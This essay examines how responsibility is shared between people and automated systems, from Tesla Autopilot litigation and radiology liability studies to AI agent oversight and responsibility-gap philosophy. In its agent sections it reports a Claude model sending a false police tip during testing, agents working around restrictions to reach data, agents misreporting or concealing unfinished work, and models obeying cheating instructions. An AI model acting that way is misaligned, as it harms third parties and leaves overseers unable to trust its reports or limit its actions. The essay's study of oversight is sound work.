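The Florida case involved bystanders. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened next.

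Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

Both the driver and the car had information that could have prevented the crash. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car covered in about 11 seconds at that speed. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact, when McGee was looking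 down.

McGee was controlling the speed with the accelerator while the car steered, and it was his job to watch for hazards. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic brakes. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that no existing car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had helped to cause McGee's inattention. They identified several defects in the design:

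- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not intended it. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on this two-lane country road. Cadillac already had a system that blocked drivers from using it on unsuitable roads.
- The car did too little to keep drivers attentive. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, and he often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again. He had already had one lockout and five audible warnings on the drive that ended in the crash.
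- The car detected the obstacles without warning him or stopping.

The last of these matters most for a counterfactual test. An expert for the victims testified that an audible warning would have given McGee enough time to avoid the crash, or at least to slow down a lot. If so, the lack of an audible warning and McGee's failure to look up were both decisive.

It is harder to show that the other defects changed the outcome. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, as drivers of ordinary cars do. Tesla concluded that he alone had caused the crash. The judge rejected this before the trial, because under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes if each was substantial. There was evidence that Autopilot had made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention with a better design. At that stage, the victims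 did not have to rule out that he would have crashed anyway.

Tesla also argued that its design matched or exceeded industry standards in 2019, and that any safety feature may encourage a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. The second argument is serious, because a jury sees the person a feature failed to protect and not the people it saved. But it justifies automatic steering better than it justifies letting drivers use the feature on unsuitable roads or reset a lockout within moments, since Tesla could have fixed both problems without giving up the benefits.

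Florida has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect when they use it in a foreseeable way. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. Marketing can affect the first test by changing what people expect. A Tesla commercial had claimed that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, but that he expected it to stop for a parked car.

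In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Juries don't explain their percentages, but Marquette Law School infers that this one accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay about $43 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, or 74% of all the money the jury awarded, although the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault.

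This looks inconsistent only if punitive damages should follow causal contribution, but a party can play a smaller part in an accident and still behave badly enough to deserve punishment. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) ties damages to causal contribution in this way, stressing that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The better question is whether Tesla behaved badly enough. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of wrongdoing so reckless that it is equivalent to manslaughter, and Tesla points out that a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case earlier in 2025.

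In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times what Tesla owes in compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

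In 2023, the first US jury to decide a case over a fatal Autopilot crash, in California, found no manufacturing defect, but one verdict isn't enough to establish how juries treat carmakers. Tesla has since settled other cases before a jury could divide the fault. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports one settlement over a 2023 death, and Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026) reports another over a car that hit a parked fire engine.

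The Florida result partly fits Awad and colleagues' prediction, because the jury gave the driver twice as much of the fault as the carmaker. If we convert the ratings in the study's representative sample into shares, the machine's side gets almost half. The carmaker's lower share in Florida is unsurprising, because the real driver was speeding and reaching for a phone, while the drivers in the articles were not. But the prediction that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers looks doubtful after a $243 million judgment.

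To divide fault, a court also needs evidence that the manufacturer may control. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. Without data from the car, a court can't find out what the car detected, and the driver's confession may be the clearest evidence available.

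### The prosecution in Tempe

A civil jury could compare McGee with Tesla because the law let it assign each a percentage of responsibility. Criminal law has no such procedure. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant committed a particular crime, and they can charge one party without deciding how much another contributed.

Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family soon after the Tempe crash. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

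The operator is a less sympathetic example of a moral crumple zone than the attentive driver in the experiments, because she had the time and the controls to act. Her conviction is defensible. Her case still matches Elish's description in one respect, because the only public finding of guilt was against her. The NTSB had also criticised Uber, but it explains accidents and cannot convict or fine anyone.

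A civil trial would probably have required a jury to compare the two, but the case settled. A jury might well have assigned Uber a larger share of the responsibility than Tesla received, because Uber had both designed the system and employed the operator.

### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

Decision aids raise a different problem because they leave a record of advice that the person could have followed. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 US adults acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that an AI system had also missed the problem, and some that an AI system had found it.

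| What participants read | Found against the radiologist: brain bleed | Found against the radiologist: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version and could have prevented the harm by reading the scan correctly, but the versions differed in how unreasonable the mistake seemed. The radiologist looked much worse when the AI had found the problem, and got little or no protection when the AI had missed it too.

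It makes sense to judge someone more harshly for ignoring a good warning, but a juror who hears about one correct warning doesn't see how often the system wrongly flags healthy patients. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes tended to help the radiologist's case, so courts should probably allow that evidence.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce their risk.

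These participants read short descriptions online and did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to real trials. The incentive is still worrying, because doctors who expect juries to punish disagreement with the AI have a reason to follow it even when their own evidence is better. Their share in the decisions would then fall for a reason unrelated to the AI's accuracy.

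### Rules that move liability with control

Lawmakers can also decide in advance who must answer for what the machine does. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars the government has authorised as self-driving. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", someone in a position to control the car who is not controlling it. Prosecutors can't charge that person over how the car drives itself. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

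The car can prompt the user-in-charge to take over, but it must allow a set period for this. The immunity lasts until that period ends, and the car must be able to cope safely if the person does not respond. A car that required an immediate takeover, like the one in Beckers and colleagues' stories, should therefore not qualify. This approach is right because it makes the time a person needs part of the test for responsibility.

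The protection does not cover systems such as the 2019 Autopilot, which require the driver to keep watching. Their users are still legally the drivers, however little they do. The Act addresses one source of confusion by making it an offence to market a vehicle as self-driving without authorisation. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

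A separate British law from 2018 governs compensation. When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to wait while the insurer and the manufacturer argue about what went wrong.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and holds manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can be liable for defects those updates introduce. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them when the victim shows they are likely. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and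 it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

Unlike the Florida jury, the directive also does not reduce the manufacturer's share of what the victim is owed when a defect and a third party's conduct, such as a driver's carelessness, both caused the harm. A manufacturer in Tesla's position could owe bystanders their full losses, about $129 million in this case rather than $43 million, and would then have to seek a contribution from the driver. It would still pay less than the Florida jury ordered, because the directive does not provide for punitive damages. If the injured person was the careless driver, a court could reduce or refuse the award.

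This separates whether the victim is compensated from how much each party contributed, while a single percentage combines the two questions. The victim gets paid in full as long as the defect was a cause, and the manufacturer and the driver can argue afterwards about their shares.

The EU's AI Act regulates how people supervise high-risk systems rather than compensation. Providers of these systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for faults, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires that supervisors be able to keep in mind automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If companies follow these rules, fewer supervisors should end up with a duty they cannot fulfil.

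The rules could still produce supervision that exists mainly on paper. A company might train its supervisors and give them a stop button, but leave them fifteen seconds for each decision. Regulators would have to check how the work is actually done, and they can't enforce these duties yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as ranking university applicants, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

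## What changes when a person only sets goals for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages or filling in web forms. Its user can approve every action, watch and interrupt, or set a goal and read the result. Under the EU's AI Act, a supervisor should be able to watch, override and stop a high-risk system, but many people who use AI agents do none of these things. Someone who only sets a goal has high-level control without monitoring, and their contribution ends before the agent starts. Whether they caused a particular act depends on how far their instructions, and the access they gave the agent, determined it.

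### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles a user can have. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' agents by risk, adopts their scale and traces the idea of graded levels back to Sheridan and Verplank. The last column of the table matches each role with the closest kind of control.

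| User's role | How the work goes | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action, and the agent acts on command | Supervisory control with very detailed instructions |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over any part | Shared control of the plan, traded control of the tasks |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | High-level control, with some influence on the means |
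| Approver | The agent asks only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission | Human in the loop for those actions only |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch | Human on the loop while the user is watching, otherwise high-level control alone |

"Approver" suggests more control than the role gives, because the user never sees most of what the agent does. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an even narrower role, in which the agent turns to the user only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve. An agent that found a workaround would never ask, even if the user would have refused to allow it. Feng and colleagues also let users set the conditions for approval in advance, which is safer because a user can require the agent to ask before any payment or deletion.

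A user's role doesn't determine how much they contribute to the outcome. Suppose one programmer approves 200 of an agent's actions in an afternoon and would have approved anything. Another lets the agent run but stops it once, just before it deletes a customer database. The first programmer formally had more control, but made no difference after giving the initial instruction.

### From approving to interrupting

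Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default the agent asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

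Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from checking each action to watching and stepping in.

That is plausible, but the averages could also combine two different groups. Some experienced users may turn off approvals and leave the agent unattended, while others keep approvals on and interrupt often. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often people interrupt in sessions without approvals.

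A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, so only the longest turns left the user uninvolved for long. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic's staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect sensible users to intervene less as an agent improves.

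The agent also starts some of the oversight itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. When it stopped, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). These questions let users influence the means as well as the goal, although the agent decides which choices to offer.

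Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 73% seemed to have a human in the loop "in some way", a much looser standard than a person approving the action. Some form of human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67%), where the agent had the most to decide, than on the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions. Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the results later.

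In a newer arrangement, software mostly replaces the person who approves an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive ones, such as deleting large numbers of files. The user gets a request for permission only if Claude keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks.

### How much work has moved to agents

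In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces this estimate as one of three measures for the public to follow. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

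Here, the "led" level means that the AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous, and in more than 90% of it the AI was at least a collaborator.

The estimate describes how Anthropic divided the work, not how much of the result each party caused, so it doesn't show that people contributed the other 74%, or that they contributed nothing to the 26%. One researcher might tell Claude to test a precisely described idea, while another tells it to find an idea worth testing. Claude could lead both projects, but the first researcher determines far more of the result. A person who accepts whatever Claude suggests could also contribute little to work that counts as collaboration.

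Claude's ratings of its own role need an outside check, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has provided a partial one. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of this speedup came from AI help. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Progress could also speed up while people still choose every goal.

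Supervision of this work is also largely automatic. IT之家 reports that one monitoring system checked over a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. The employees who gave the agents their tasks presumably look at the results too.

Longer tasks leave more decisions to the agent. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours about half the time, up from about an hour in March 2025. If a programmer makes one important choice every ten minutes, a 27-hour task involves about 160 choices, and the agent may make all of them without the person who set the goal.

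Even so, nobody can calculate the human share from a task's length, because a long task may come with a detailed specification that settles most of those choices. METR's figure also describes what models can do rather than what people let them do, and it counts the hours a person would need, not the time the agent spends working alone.

### When cheating pays

A vague goal can also make it easier to ask for something dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more if they reported a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it.

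One group gave the machine explicit rules, stating which number to report for each roll. Another group only set a goal, using a dial that ran from accuracy to profit. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules and 12–16% of those who set a goal. The pattern held whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to.

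Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie. Turning a dial towards profit has the same effect but feels more respectable. Some of the difference in dishonesty between the two methods may come from the controls themselves, since a dial makes it easy to move a little way from the honest end. But the gap is too large for that to be a convincing explanation on its own.

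The goal-setters had nearly as much influence over the lie as the rule-writers did. The die had already landed, so the machine could earn more only by misreporting the roll. If the goal-setters had set the dial to accuracy, the report would have been true. Setting a vague goal made their choice easier but only slightly weakened the connection between that choice and the lie.

The connection between the goal a person sets and an agent's dishonesty is looser when the agent can reach the goal honestly. Suppose a shop's sales agent makes false claims to 1 customer in 100 if the owner tells it to sell honestly, and to 10 in 100 if the owner tells it to maximise sales. If every customer misled under the honest instruction would also have been misled under the instruction to maximise sales, nine out of ten false claims made under the second instruction would not have happened under the first. The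 owner's wording was therefore probably decisive for any particular false claim made under the second instruction.

But the owner could not have predicted that particular lie. If they knew both rates, they should have expected only a 9% chance of causing a false claim to any one customer, so their degree of blame is 0.09 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. Over 100 customers, they should have expected to cause about nine false claims. People who set vague goals can honestly say they didn't foresee a particular act, even when they could easily have foreseen that something like it would happen.

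Köbis and colleagues also had people instruct either another person or a language model in ordinary language. The models were far more likely than people to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Specific warnings against cheating reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Delegating to a machine can therefore give a dishonest person more influence over the outcome than delegating to a human, who might refuse the order and so keep the dishonest wish from being carried out.

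### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the site's form, the model indicated that it might have information about the case. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

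No person chose to send the police a false tip. People at Anthropic chose the general job, the page was selected at random, and Claude chose the particular task and submitted the form. Anthropic also gave the model access to live websites, without which the form could not have reached the police. Fortune doesn't mention anyone reviewing the submission before Claude made it. The tip didn't reach investigators because it was labeled as spam, and Anthropic's own checks came much too late to stop it.

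Changing the job's design, the live access or the model alone would have prevented the tip, so a counterfactual analysis counts the people who designed the job, those who allowed live access and the model as causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. But if no one intervened during the test, Douer and Meyer's formula gives a human share of zero, because it counts the earlier human decisions as part of the machine, as it does with the surgeon's instructions to ROBODOC.

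Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, alongside others such as getting around a fee or an access token to reach data. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The Philadelphia tip looks different, because filling in a form is an obvious choice when the job is to invent and perform a task on a web page, and the accounts of the case mention no restriction that Claude had to get around.

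*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, reports that Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits. The company added that vague tasks come up every day in real use, so it also relies on training and automatic checks. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate.

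### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that requiring a person to approve an agent's work before submission would often fail, because the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

Mitchell and colleagues begin with the user's double role. Someone who asks an agent to build a website wants the website, but must also check that the agent acts safely. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests the user stops reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". A user who clicks "approve" without reading still controls whether the agent proceeds, but adds no information of their own.

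A person can hardly read everything either, because an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and messages faster than anyone can review them. The agent's account of its own work may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests. They also lose practice at the work they are supposed to check, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

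Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers often use people's responses to train the next version of a model. If tired users approve bad actions, training on those approvals may reinforce the actions, so one user's lapse could affect what agents do for other people.

One proposal is for developers to add pauses at important moments and design displays that help people catch up with what an agent has done. Another is for employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them ways to keep their skills. These are sensible proposals, although pauses only help if they are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

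The argument is stronger for approvals than for oversight in general. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, chatbots, or users' own accounts of their work. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, which we would not expect if oversight simply declined with use. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments, and they exclude people who stopped using the agent. Requesting approval for fewer routine actions would probably improve oversight, because people could give each request more attention.

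### Control before the agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that the person exercise most of their control before and after the agent works. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. Of the supervisor's five tasks, planning, teaching and learning from the results therefore matter more than before. The person still monitors and intervenes, but only in situations they have specified in advance.

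The paper's example is a researcher whose agent handles dozens of her email messages an hour. Before the agent starts, she writes what the paper calls a normative agenda. This sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule settles the matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she reads the records and revises the agenda.

Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, but most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The person who set its goals might have approved each refusal without noticing the problem, because it is visible only when the refusals are viewed together. By reading the week's records, she can see the pattern and tell the agent to give students priority. For harms of this kind, reading the records for an hour may give her more influence than approving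 individual refusals all week.

A manager has to be more explicit with an agent than with a human assistant. She can ask an assistant whether they understand why students matter, and correct any misunderstanding in conversation. An agent may answer correctly without changing how it behaves, so her agenda needs something to enforce it, such as training that makes the agent follow it or software that blocks forbidden actions.

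The proposal still depends on human attention. The researcher has to read the records carefully and often, and a company could turn the process into paperwork that creates an illusion of control. The records can also be wrong. The paper cites tests of working agents in which some reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, so she would need to check her calendar and mailbox as well as the agent's account. The paper concludes that if people can't write, inspect and revise an agenda that the agent follows, they should put off using agents for high-risk work. This standard is demanding, but it is reasonable if the agenda is supposed to replace watching the agent.

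### An act that no one foresaw

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that users owe an explanation when their agent causes a harm nobody expected, even if they did nothing wrong and deserve no blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. According to the paper, users had that opportunity earlier, when they could have taken precautions against harms of that type.

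This may be enough to show that someone must answer for the harm, but it doesn't show that they caused it. A person can cause something without foreseeing it, such as by accidentally knocking over a glass, but only if a different choice would have changed what happened. If the email agent sends an unpublished manuscript to a journalist, the researcher's causal role depends on what she had told the agent.

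- If she had said nothing about manuscripts and the agent would have obeyed a ban, her omission was a cause, even if the possibility never occurred to her.
- If she had banned it and the agent sent the manuscript anyway, a firmer ban might have made no difference. Her instructions were then not a cause, but giving the agent access to the manuscript was, and so was the provider's failure to make it obey.
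- If she had banned forwarding manuscripts and the agent pasted the main results into a reply, a broader ban would have prevented it. Her wording was a cause, although it may have been perfectly reasonable.

A person who controls an agent in advance can therefore be causally responsible for an act they did not foresee, provided the agent responds to that control. A company with many agents could estimate how strongly they respond. Suppose half its managers ban forwarding certain documents and half allow it, and the agents forward them in 10% of cases under a ban and 90% without one. Knowing the manager's rule then removes 53% of the uncertainty about whether an agent will forward a document. If the agents ignored the rule, knowing it would remove none of the uncertainty.

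The Philadelphia tip shows why the kind of control a person uses matters. An instruction not to submit forms might have prevented it, but Fortune reports that in a separate incident Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. Cutting off live internet access would have prevented the tip whatever Claude tried to do. Although nobody who decided to allow that access was thinking about murder investigations, their decision is therefore a more certain cause of the tip than the loose wording of the job.

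## Is anyone responsible when the operator's share is small?

When a machine does something harmful that no person chose, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, some philosophers think nobody may meet the conditions for being responsible. They call this a responsibility gap. A small human share in Douer and Meyer's ResQu model does not confirm that a gap exists, because the share covers only the operator, and someone else may have made the decision that led to the harm.

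### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term to describe machines that learn. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. The operator of a learning machine lacks enough control over some of what it does.
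3. The manufacturer lacks it too, because the machine's behaviour depends on what it learns in use.
4. No one else has enough control, and the machine cannot be responsible itself.
5. Therefore, no one is responsible for some of what the machine does.

The instructions for an ordinary product tell the user what to expect, so control passes from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The lift also has to try things out to learn, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

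*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. Users, developers and others each lack complete control over an agent, so it might commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is plausible only if the control it requires can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who uses a device they know to be dangerous and to behave at random is responsible for the harm it does, even if they did not foresee the particular accident.

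The second premise is true of only some operators. The operator in Tempe could have braked. Matthias gives a better example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Nobody there can check its answers, and if every clinic had an expert, nobody would need the program. But hospitals and factories often use such programs alongside experts. The radiologists, for example, found many more lesions than their classifier would have found alone.

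The same program is a problem for the third premise. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias concludes that they are not responsible for a false alarm, because this was the best they could do. That is a good justification for their choice, but it doesn't show that they had no control. They decided that more healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis, even though they could not tell which ones.

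Matthias argues that statistical knowledge of this kind does not settle the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not guarantee that a particular one will. This seems wrong. A careful buyer needs to know the error rate, and installing a machine whose error rate is too high for the job can be negligent.

The fourth premise leaves out the people who buy machines, set them up and permit their use. Once we include them, there are often too many people involved for any of them to seem responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to this problem or to the question of whether groups can be responsible.

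Groups can create responsibility gaps without any machine. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses a voting problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three managers will ship a product only if it is both safe and legal, and they vote on the two questions separately. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only safe, and one thinks it is only legal. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the product ships although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. The paper cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that procedures like this can avoid both gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person decides everything. A company might reasonably accept an occasional gap rather than let one person do that.

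Even if all four premises hold in a particular case, the result may be an ordinary accident. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle with no ability to learn on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole, no one is responsible, and society bears the cost. The lack of a responsible person is a responsibility gap only if there is some reason to think someone ought to be responsible.

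### Supervising a collaboration

Nyholm objects to treating machines as if they acted alone. An automated car pursues a goal and follows rules, but a passenger chose the destination, engineers and lawmakers set the rules, and someone can stop the car or update its software. Nyholm therefore describes the car and these people as collaborators.

An operator who does little of the work can be compared to an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible. A person can therefore do very little of the work and still be responsible for the whole result.

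Nyholm suggests identifying the responsible person by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and job roles also matter. The answers point to the driver when the driver supervises the car, and to the manufacturer's engineers when the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps adjusting how it drives. They may also point to several people, and Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility among them.

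This is a good reply to Matthias when the human can really supervise. But Nyholm's supervising driver would take over if necessary, and a driver with one second's warning can't do that. Engineers who can update the software after a crash have some control over future crashes, but this doesn't show that they had control over the crash that already happened unless they could have found the fault beforehand.

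Nyholm accepts that there could be a genuine responsibility gap if people completely lost control of a machine, or if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a more realistic possibility, an AI agent that trades shares from bank accounts it controls and has no identifiable owner. Someone presumably launched it and may well be responsible for what it does, but a victim who can't find that person would face much the same practical problem as if no one were responsible.

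### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person to approve each action.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change to match if either were different. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A factory's classifier would fail in the same way if it had learned to reject boards photographed under a particular lamp, even if most of those boards happened to be faulty.

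The reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers as well as the operator, and they can be broad or narrow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of a car that brakes and merges correctly but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

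A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. If a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the weapon is under human control and the commander is guilty.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think responsibility gaps can occur when different people meet different halves of the tracing condition. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but let commanders decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. In a factory, an engineer might know that the classifier misses hairline cracks, while the manager who answers for quality believes it catches everything.

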